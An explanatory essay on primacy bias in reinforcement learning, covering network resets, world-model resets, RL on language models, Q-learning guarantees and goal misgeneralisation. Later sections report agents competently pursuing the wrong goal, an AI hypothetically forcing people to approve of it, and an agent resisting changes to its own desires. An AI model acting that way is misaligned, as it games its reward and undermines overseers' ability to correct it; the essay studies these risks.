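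The ProcGen result supports the idea that changing data damages an agent's features, but less directly than the classifier experiment. Earlier research found that a network trained to copy another can generalise better than the original even if the data never changed. Igl and colleagues also picked games where PPO did much worse on new levels than on training levels, so ITER had more room to improve performance. And they replaced the network repeatedly, so the gains could come from removing damage that arose at any point in training.

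### World models

Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. They still store real transitions, but mainly to train this model. The actor and critic learn mostly from transitions that the model generates. Early data could therefore affect either the actor and critic or the world model.

Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, tested resets of the actor and critic in both plain SAC and MBPO, which uses SAC to learn from short sequences generated by a learned model. On Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, resets at 32 updates per step greatly improved SAC but made MBPO worse.

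The comparison wasn't quite fair to resets, because plain SAC had 100,000 steps between resets and MBPO had only 20,000. The schedule that D'Oro and colleagues suggest for SAC would allow 80,000 steps between resets at this replay ratio. MBPO may therefore have done worse partly because its agent had too little time to recover from each reset.

Qiao and colleagues found stronger evidence by varying how often they updated each part. MBPO's returns on Hopper improved as they raised the agent's replay ratio from 1, and fell only at 80, the highest value they tried. Plain SAC already performs worse at 20. MBPO was much more sensitive to extra updates of the world model, which it updates once every 250 steps by default. Doubling that rate made little difference, but at five or ten times the default, returns on Hopper fell sharply.

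Qiao and colleagues give two reasons why the agent is better protected than the world model. The world model can generate far more transitions than the agent could collect, so the agent is less likely to overfit a few of them. The imagined transitions also contain errors, which vary the data much as image augmentation does for a classifier. The world model has neither protection because it has to learn from the limited real data.

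They therefore reset the world model but not the agent. In MBPO, whose world model is an ensemble of seven networks, they re-initialised the last two hidden layers of each network every 20,000 steps. The table shows final returns without and with these resets, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Default model updates | 5 times as many | 10 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,455 → 3,588 | 2,374 → 3,781 | 2,631 → 3,123 |
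| Walker2d | 3,812 → 3,612 | 3,997 → 4,128 | 2,398 → 3,266 |
| Humanoid | 4,012 → 3,123 | 3,546 → 4,321 | 3,135 → 4,104 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,893 → 10,024 | 11,783 → 11,393 | 11,847 → 11,748 |

World-model resets helped on three of the four tasks when the model received many updates, but often hurt at the default update rate. Resets had a similar effect on SAC, helping at high replay ratios and seeming to hurt at 1 update per step.

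Resets mostly repaired the harm from too many updates and didn't improve the best agents. On Humanoid, for example, the highest return with resets was 4,321, while an agent without resets reached 4,452 at twice the default rate. Hopper was the only task where the best result with resets was higher than the best without them, and the confidence intervals overlap.

DreamerV2, which learns from images, showed the same pattern on 20 Control Suite tasks. Every 200,000 steps, Qiao and colleagues moved one layer of the world model 80% of the way towards random weights, a form of shrink-and-perturb. This lowered the IQM from 687 to 633 at the default update rate, but raised it from 534 to 673 at ten times that rate.

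The reset world models better predicted transitions from a separate SAC agent that had trained for a million steps. Resets therefore improved the world model itself, making it more accurate about the kind of skilled behaviour that MBPO's agent still had to learn.

Qiao and colleagues also ran a version of the 2022 transplant experiment. They took a poorly performing agent whose world model had received ten times the usual number of updates, and used its policy to fill the starting buffer of a new agent with the same settings. The new agent learned faster than one that started with random actions, and its world model was more accurate. The poor agent's policy could therefore produce useful data. Its failure might have come from starting with random data or from training heavily on very little data, and the experiment can't separate the two.

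These tests show that too much training damages a world model and that a partial reset can repair it. None of them varied when the extra updates took place, so the damage could build up at any stage.

### Language models trained on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics, and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues use "primacy bias" in a broader sense, in which the early experience is pretraining, the long first phase when the model learns from large amounts of text.

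The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem (16 in this study) and makes the better ones more likely. It has no replay buffer and no critic whose estimates could diverge, so the early-data effect must have a different mechanism from the one in replay-based agents. It is closer to warm-starting, with pretraining as the first round of training.

Nguyen and colleagues can't control what a language model saw in pretraining, so they began with their unevenly pretrained classifier, which sorted images of handwritten digits. The i-th most common digit appeared in pretraining with a probability proportional to

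i^(−β)

With β = 1.2, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the images and the rarest less than 3%. The researchers then trained the classifier with GRPO on mostly common digits, mostly rare digits, or an even mix.

They measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, this is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@128 therefore shows which answers a model can find, even if it rarely does.

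Training on common digits or an even mix reduced the pretrained classifier's coverage. Training on rare digits raised it at first, but coverage later fell as the classifier forgot the common ones. A classifier that began GRPO with random weights didn't lose coverage. Fewer weights changed when pretraining was more uneven. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was still relying on its old features.

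### Near-linear change in language models

They looked for the same sign in publicly available language models by checking whether a linear approximation around the starting weights could reproduce each tuned model's predictions. They measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained to imitate worked examples. The internal features of the reinforcement learning models had also changed much less than those of the other two.

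This is good evidence that reinforcement learning changed these models only slightly. It doesn't show that pretraining prevented larger changes, because the models differed in their data and training methods, and some may not have needed to change much. The evidence from individual weights is also less clear than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. They report that reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than imitation does, but one imitation model had a higher share of unchanged weights (69.5%) than two reinforcement learning models (45.5% and 53.8%).

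### Easy problems, hard problems and forgetting

Nguyen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems they had sorted by difficulty. They left out problems the model still couldn't solve after an initial round of reinforcement learning. The table shows Pass@128 on three test sets after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
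|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems or on the full set reduced coverage on all three tests. Training on hard problems raised coverage slightly on two tests and lowered it on the third. Each row comes from a single run without error bars, and the gain on MATH-500 is one problem in 500. The drops of about 5 points on Minerva after training on easy problems or the full set are more convincing than any of the gains.

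Results for a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, give even less support to the idea that training on hard problems expands coverage. Training only on hard problems lowered its Pass@128 from 61.0% to 57.8% on OlympiadBench and from 91.3% to 89.1% on MATH-500, and left it almost unchanged on Minerva. Training on all problems lowered it much further on OlympiadBench and MATH-500, to 50.4% and 83.4%, so using only hard problems mainly limited the loss.

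The models also learned slowly from hard problems, even when they trained on nothing else. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, but there is a simpler explanation in how GRPO works. It learns by comparing 16 answers to the same problem, so it gets no signal when all of them are wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers will be wrong 85% of the time. Hard problems did produce smaller gradients in these experiments, as this explanation predicts.

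Training on hard problems for longer, up to 2,048 steps, made the trade-off clearer. Qwen solved more and more of the test problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. Some of these successes may be luck, since the starting model would probably solve a few of these problems if given another 128 attempts, but luck wouldn't explain why the number kept rising with training. Over the same period, Qwen lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before, and its overall Pass@128 fell.

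Nguyen and colleagues think this could settle a disagreement about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they can already do. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has few old solutions to lose, so new ones raise its coverage. On standard mathematics tests, which contain many problems it could already solve, forgetting can hide the gains.

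## Whether early experience changes an agent's values or only its learning speed

Bad early experience could make the can-collecting robot take longer to become good at its job, or keep it from ever becoming as good as it otherwise would have. Or the robot might collect just as many cans in its usual office but learn to head for the kitchen and ignore cans anywhere else. Only this last effect changes the robot's values, meaning what it pursues in situations unlike its training.

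### What return can show

Most experiments on the primacy bias measure return on a single fixed reward, in the same task the agent trained on. A low return on quadruped-run means that the simulated animal runs badly. It provides almost no evidence about the agent's goals, because nobody tests the agent in situations where it could competently pursue something else.

Nikishin and colleagues introduce the bias with an example that is also about skill. Bob, a guitarist, spends long nights practising a hard passage with awkward fingering. A friend shows him an easier way, which he understands, but he keeps falling back on the old one in rehearsals. His early practice has made him a worse player, but he is still trying to play the same passage.

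Return also doesn't reliably show whether the harm is permanent. The heavily primed agents in the 2022 experiments hadn't recovered after almost a million steps, but they might have recovered after ten million.

Warm-started classifiers are more relevant to whether early experience changes an agent's goals, because early data changed their answers on new images, which the training data didn't determine. But a classifier doesn't pursue goals, and its extra errors just look like lower accuracy.

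### A theorem that predicts only a delay

Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, comes with a guarantee that a bad start does no permanent harm. In its original form, it keeps its value estimates in a table and changes one entry after each transition:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal values, the returns the agent would get by taking action a and then acting as well as possible.

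The proof has conditions. A set of course notes, also titled *Q-Learning*, lists these:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Tsitsiklis notes that Watkins and Dayan also assumed bounded rewards.

The theorem places no condition on the starting estimates. A table shaped by any finite amount of misleading experience is another possible starting point, and the theorem applies from there. When its conditions hold, early data can delay convergence but can't change the values the agent converges to.

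The condition on step sizes determines how much of an early error survives. If the target stays fixed, each update removes a share α of the error, so after n updates the remaining share is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

For step sizes below 1, the remaining share of the original error falls to zero only if the step sizes add up to infinity. If they shrink too quickly, as in the series 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. The second condition, that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, lets random noise average out. A constant step size of 0.1 violates this condition, so the estimates never stop fluctuating, but only 0.5% of an early error is left after 50 updates.

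Two experiments on deep agents also suggest that the harm from early training is reversible. A fresh agent learned well from a failed agent's replay buffer, and many of the primed agents in the later replication slowly recovered.

### A bad start with two options

A small example shows how the same early error can cause either a delay or a permanent loss. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between option A, which pays 1, and option B, which pays 2. There are no later rewards to consider. The agent correctly values A at 1 but, after a bad start, values B at 0. It picks the option with the higher estimate except when it explores. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for B after n visits is

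2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

B's estimated value is 0.94 after six visits and 1.04 after seven, so B overtakes A on the seventh. If the agent chooses at random 5% of the time, it tries B on 2.5% of trials and needs about 280 trials to reach seven visits. Over those trials its total reward is about 287, compared with 560 for an agent that always picks B. From then on it prefers B, and the early error no longer matters.

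If the agent stops exploring before the seventh visit, it chooses A forever and earns half of what it could. Singh et al. describe the underlying trade-off between choosing the action that currently looks best and trying actions that improve the agent's knowledge.

Exploration that fades gradually can lead to either outcome. If the chance of trying B on trial t is 1/t, the expected number of visits reaches seven at around trial 616 and grows without limit. If the chance is 1/t², the expected total is only about 1.6 visits, so the agent almost certainly never learns that B is better.

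In all these cases, the agent pursues the higher payoff. Its early experience affects which option it expects to provide that payoff, so the example does not show a change of goal.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

Real agents don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their training ends, so they can't try anything infinitely often. They also choose their own data, and an agent that undervalues an action will rarely try it. In a neural network, the errors don't shrink independently, and the estimates can diverge. Any of these could permanently lower the agent's return instead of only delaying its learning.

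A change of goal depends on unfamiliar situations, which the theorem rules out by assuming that the agent has tried every action in every state. If a robot stores its value estimates in a table, a can in the hallway belongs either to a state it has visited often, where the reward determines the estimate, or to one it has never visited, where the estimate keeps its arbitrary starting value.

A network gives an estimate for the hallway anyway, based on what it learned elsewhere. If all the training cans were in the kitchen, the reward can't have determined whether the agent learned to head for cans or for kitchens. Early experience might have determined this, but so might the network's architecture or how easy each goal was to learn.

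### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designer rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, mostly using agents trained with PPO on modified ProcGen games.

In CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

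Another agent trained in mazes where the reward was at a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, even though half were useless.

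The CoinRun results also show why an agent's values need to be tested separately from its value estimates. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, with the highest ones next to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right and went through. An agent pursuing what its critic rated highest would have stayed at the wall.

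These experiments show that the same reward can fit more than one goal, but they don't show that early data determines which goal an agent learns, because nobody varied what the agents experienced first. The agents behaved consistently across random seeds, which change the initial weights and usually the first experiences too. This is evidence against a large role for small chance differences at the start, because if they determined the goal, some runs should have produced agents that went for the coin. However, every run used the same kind of levels throughout, so none of the agents had a systematically different start.

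Early learning could still plausibly matter. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt goals that are easier to learn than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback, and agents will probably learn such goals first. Once running to the right earns the full reward, the agent has no errors left from which to learn about coins.

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. However, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a small share of such levels doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right goal, because training that only approximately maximises average return can still produce the wrong one. For example, if 2% of levels have randomly placed coins and the agent misses all of those coins, it loses only about 2% of its average reward.

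The paper proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best possible return there, so an agent with low regret on every level can't neglect the rare ones. In tests on small grid worlds, choosing training levels by regret was more robust than choosing them at random, although it didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

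### Maze agents trained on two goals in turn

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that gives replay-based agents the same experience in two different orders and then tests their goals in unfamiliar situations, though one may exist. The closest is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which used PPO to train agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in randomly generated mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more.

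Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Many of the objects were new to the agent. They used its choices to give each object a score, as in chess ratings. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar mazes were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training required this.

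Early goals had a lasting effect on what agents pursued. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. Return alone would not have revealed this, because in the example learning curves, performance often dropped when the goal changed but then recovered quickly. The old object was also absent from the second stage, so agents had no reason to lose the first goal.

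Reversing the order of the two goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably, but only when the goals shared a feature, such as colour. For instance, crosses often ended up with a much lower score when they appeared in the second goal than in the first.

A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model reproduces this pattern. Suppose each feature starts with a weight of 0 and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on an object raises the weights of its colour and shape equally until its value reaches 1. After training on a red cross, "red" and "cross" each have a weight of 0.5. A red diamond then starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to "red" and "diamond".

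The agent ends up valuing a red cross at 1.25 and a red diamond at 1. It would prefer the diamond if the order were reversed. If the second object is a blue diamond instead, it shares no features with the red cross and starts with no learned value, so all four features end up at 0.5 in either order. Psychologists call the interference from a shared feature "blocking". Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles a standard theory of animal conditioning.

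The same calculation suggests that a replay buffer could remove the effect. If the agent keeps the data from both stages and trains until it values both objects at exactly 1, "red" ends up at 2/3 and each shape at 1/3, whichever object came first. A deep network may not behave this way, because its features also change during training. Warm-started classifiers still differed from those trained from scratch, even though all the early data stayed in their training set.

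Brown and Young also measured how well different models predicted the choices of all 298 agents, including extra agents that trained with distracting objects in the maze. A lower loss means a better prediction.

| Model | Loss | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|
| Takes account of both stages and their order | 0.1513 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order | 0.1534 | 87.1% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 77.3% |

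An agent's history clearly mattered, but knowing which goal came first improved the predictions only a little. These averages may understate the effect of order because they include agents with only one goal and agents whose two goals had nothing in common. Of the 96 agents that trained on two goals without distracting objects, only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature.

The evidence is also limited because each agent was trained with a single random seed, and none had a replay buffer or resets. The rewarded object changed between stages, so the experiment shows that an old goal can persist under a new reward, not that early data determines which goal an agent learns when a fixed reward is ambiguous. Preferences also varied with the set-up. These agents usually relied more on shape than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour.

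Training order can also favour the objective trained last. *OrthAlign* (2025) describes a method for training language models to be both harmless and helpful, in separate stages. Helpfulness scored 71.1% when it was trained last and 61.9% when it was trained first, while harmlessness scored 92.7% when last and 88.1% when first. These differences partly offset each other in the average score, which was 79.6% with helpfulness last and 77.3% with harmlessness last. The paper concludes that the method is robust to the order, but the individual scores show a larger effect than the average does. These are benchmark scores for the trained objectives, so they don't show what the models would pursue in unfamiliar situations.

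### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory implies a larger role for an agent's early rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, explains that they see human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. When something rewarding happens, such as a friend smiling, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations.

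*Shard theory is it true for humans* repeats an example from shard theory in which a baby enjoys drinking juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, and later to work out where one might be. In this account, early rewards can have lasting effects because a shard influences what the baby does next. A baby that looks for juice gets more rewards for finding it, which strengthens the habit. This resembles the loop in which a poor policy collects poor data, except that this loop reinforces a goal.

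Shard theorists also apply the idea to artificial agents. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes the theory as a research programme on how an agent's training rewards relate to the values it learns.

One version of shard theory holds that value formation is "very path dependent and relatively architecture independent". A reply in the discussion of *Shard theory is it true for humans* is that people are probably much more like each other than like dogs. Since people grow up with very different experiences, this suggests that their inborn structure limits what they come to value. The post itself criticizes the theory for neglecting top-down influences on learning. For example, someone who reads that juice damages teeth may start to avoid it without having a bad experience with it.

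The claim that an agent's values depend on its history is also weaker than the claim of primacy, because the values could reflect all its past rewards without the earliest ones counting for more. This is roughly how the order-blind model represented Brown and Young's agents.

### Byrnes on desires and the reward function

Steven Byrnes expects continued learning to gradually remove most early differences. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he discusses "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence that would combine actor-critic learning with a learned model of the world. One learning process would improve the agent's beliefs, and another, similar to TD learning, would adjust its desires to match the reward function. The longer the second process ran, the closer the match would become, whatever the agent had wanted at first. This is similar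 to the Q-learning theorem's result for value estimates.

Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because reward functions have flaws. An AI rewarded for human approval might learn to force people to approve. Designers could try to prevent this by stopping updates to its desires at some point, but its final desires would then depend on what it happened to acquire earlier or later in training, and perhaps even on the random seed. He considers this path dependence a minor danger, partly because it still seems possible to make some guesses about the result. In his terms, goal misgeneralisation happens when desires fail to update, and specification gaming (exploiting flaws in the reward) happens when updates to them make things worse.

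An agent could also stop the updates itself. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". The agent in the two-option example misses B by accident, whereas this kind of agent would avoid B because it foresees that B would change its desires. In an earlier post, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that an agent resists such changes because it judges them by its current values. He treats this resistance as a strong default rather than a certainty, since people are often glad their desires have changed over the years.

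Early learning can persist despite repeated contact with the thing it concerns. If someone finds the idea of spiders frightening, meeting a harmless one still scares them, and the fear seems to confirm that the spider was worth fearing. Byrnes, who credits Scott Alexander with describing this pattern, says thousands of such encounters might not correct the reaction.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post doubts that innate rewards control human values as closely as Byrnes suggests. The commenter thinks people learn much of their morality from culture, extend it by reasoning, and gradually come to feel that the conclusions are right. Utilitarian ethics, for instance, would have seemed strange to almost everyone before the 18th century, but some people now find it intuitively compelling.

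Desires may also change even when no new reward discourages them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that an AI's desires about outcomes will eventually crowd out its desires to be honest or helpful. So a value that an agent acquired early and protected from further training might still not last.

Shard theorists and Byrnes could both accept that an early desire may persist if the agent never receives a reward that contradicts it. Much of their disagreement is about how often that happens. A CoinRun agent that finds every coin at the end of the level receives no such reward, however long it trains.

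### An experiment that could decide the matter

To find out whether early data changes goals, researchers could give two groups of agents the same data in opposite orders:

1. Offer a reward of 1 for reaching any red object. Record equal amounts of experience from mazes containing a red cross and mazes containing a red diamond.
2. Add the cross data to the first group's replay buffers and then the diamond data. Reverse the order for the second group. Train the agents as the data arrives, with the same number of updates, but don't let them act.
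3. Keep training on the full buffer until both groups earn the same return in ordinary training mazes.
4. Copy each agent, reset all of the copy's networks and retrain it until its return matches the original's.
5. Test all the agents in mazes with both a red cross and a red diamond, and with pairs such as a blue cross and a red ring.

The reward gives the agents no reason to prefer red crosses to red diamonds or the reverse, so any preference between them would be one that the reward did not determine. Without matched returns, an agent might choose crosses only because it is bad at reaching diamonds. For the same reason, the tests should record how often an agent reaches neither object.

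Two agents can also differ by chance even when they receive their data in the same order. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which studies language models trained on several sources of human preferences, offers a suitable yardstick. It divides the difference between models trained in different orders by the difference between repeated runs:

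ρ = difference between orders / difference between repeated runs

If repeated runs differ by 4 percentage points in how often they choose the cross, and agents trained in opposite orders differ by 12, ρ is 3. A ρ close to 1 would mean that training order had no detectable effect on goals. If ρ were well above 1 and agents preferred the object they had trained on first, early data would have changed their values. A preference for the later object would show an effect of recent data instead.

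The resets would test whether the effect of the early data is stored in the weights. After a full reset, both groups would have new random weights and identical buffers, so their preferences should no longer differ systematically. If the original agents differed and the reset ones didn't, the early data must have acted through the old weights.

Because the agents never act in this version of the test, their value estimates could diverge and spoil the result, but a normalised critic would reduce that risk. Researchers should also run a second version in which the agents collect their own data, in mazes that sometimes contain both objects. An agent that had learned to prefer crosses would store more experience with crosses in its buffer. If the groups still differed after a full reset, the difference would have to come from their buffers.

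### What a reset can't undo

A full reset erases any goal encoded in the network's weights but keeps the replay buffer, which Nikishin and colleagues call "the core of its knowledge". If every can in the buffer was in the kitchen, the new network trains on data that still doesn't distinguish the goal of finding cans from the goal of reaching the kitchen. Langosco and colleagues found consistent results across seeds, which suggests that a new network would often learn the same wrong goal again.

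A reset has a better chance of changing the goal if later data contains the missing evidence. Suppose the robot's first 200,000 transitions all come from days when the cans were in the kitchen, and 10% of the next 200,000 come from days when they were elsewhere. The old network may have learned to recognise kitchens before it saw any of the later data. A new network trains on all 400,000 transitions from the first batch, and 5% of them distinguish the two goals.

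The agent's own behaviour may keep such evidence out of the buffer. A robot that always heads for the kitchen will rarely find a can in the hallway, so its buffer will contain few examples of cans there. Resetting its networks more often would not fill that gap. The designer would have to change the data, for instance by moving the cans or having another robot collect some of the experience.

Stored rewards can also be out of date. If the designer first rewarded the robot for visiting the kitchen and later switched to rewarding it for each can, the old transitions would still contain the old rewards. A new network would learn from both the old and new rewards unless someone recalculated the old ones or deleted the old transitions.

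Resets that preserve more of the agent may preserve more of its goal. When SPR is reset, it keeps its early layers, which may have learned to detect kitchens but not cans. In ITER, a new network copies the old one's policy and so probably inherits its goal.

Restoring an agent's skill can even make a wrong goal a bigger problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with learned models of its environment and its reward. If its reward model is biased, improving its environment model makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, a reset might help a clumsy robot reach the kitchen every time. Its return would rise as long as the cans stayed there, but would not show that the robot was heading for the kitchen rather than the cans.
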